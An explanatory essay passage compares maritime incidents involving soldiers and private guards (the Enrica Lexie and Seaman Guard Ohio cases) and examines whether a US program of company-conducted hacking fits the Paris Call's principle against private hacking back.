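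Using private guards instead of soldiers may shorten a dispute between states, but it does not always prevent one. In 2012 Italian marines protecting the tanker Enrica Lexie mistook two Indian fishermen for pirates and shot them dead. Because the marines were soldiers, Italy claimed immunity for them, and its dispute with India lasted until 2021. Private guards could not have claimed that immunity, so an ordinary criminal court might have settled the matter sooner. But in 2013 India detained 35 crew members and private guards from the Seaman Guard Ohio, a ship belonging to an American security company, over the weapons on board. Britain pressed for four years for the release of the six British guards among them before an Indian court acquitted everyone.

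Private status therefore makes it easier for governments to stay out of a dispute, but does not guarantee it. The American hacking program loses most of this advantage because every operation is officially an act of the government. However, the government can stop an operation that is going wrong and has someone who can explain it to the other side. During a crisis, that may be more useful than being able to deny involvement.

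### The Paris Call

Many governments have agreed, at least in principle, that companies should not hack back. The eighth of the nine principles in the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace commits supporters to take steps to prevent companies and other non-state actors from hacking back "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the call in November 2018, and it has more than 1,200 supporters, including about 80 states and many technology companies. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China have not.

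The Paris Call is not binding and does not define hacking back, so supporters can disagree about whether decoys and beacons count. Its wording does not cover companies that hack for a government. The American program is therefore probably consistent with the text, since each operation officially serves a federal purpose. The hardest case would be an operation that a company proposed under a contract with a robbed bank. The US government could say that federal officials had approved it for their own reasons, but another supporter could fairly question whether it really served a federal purpose.
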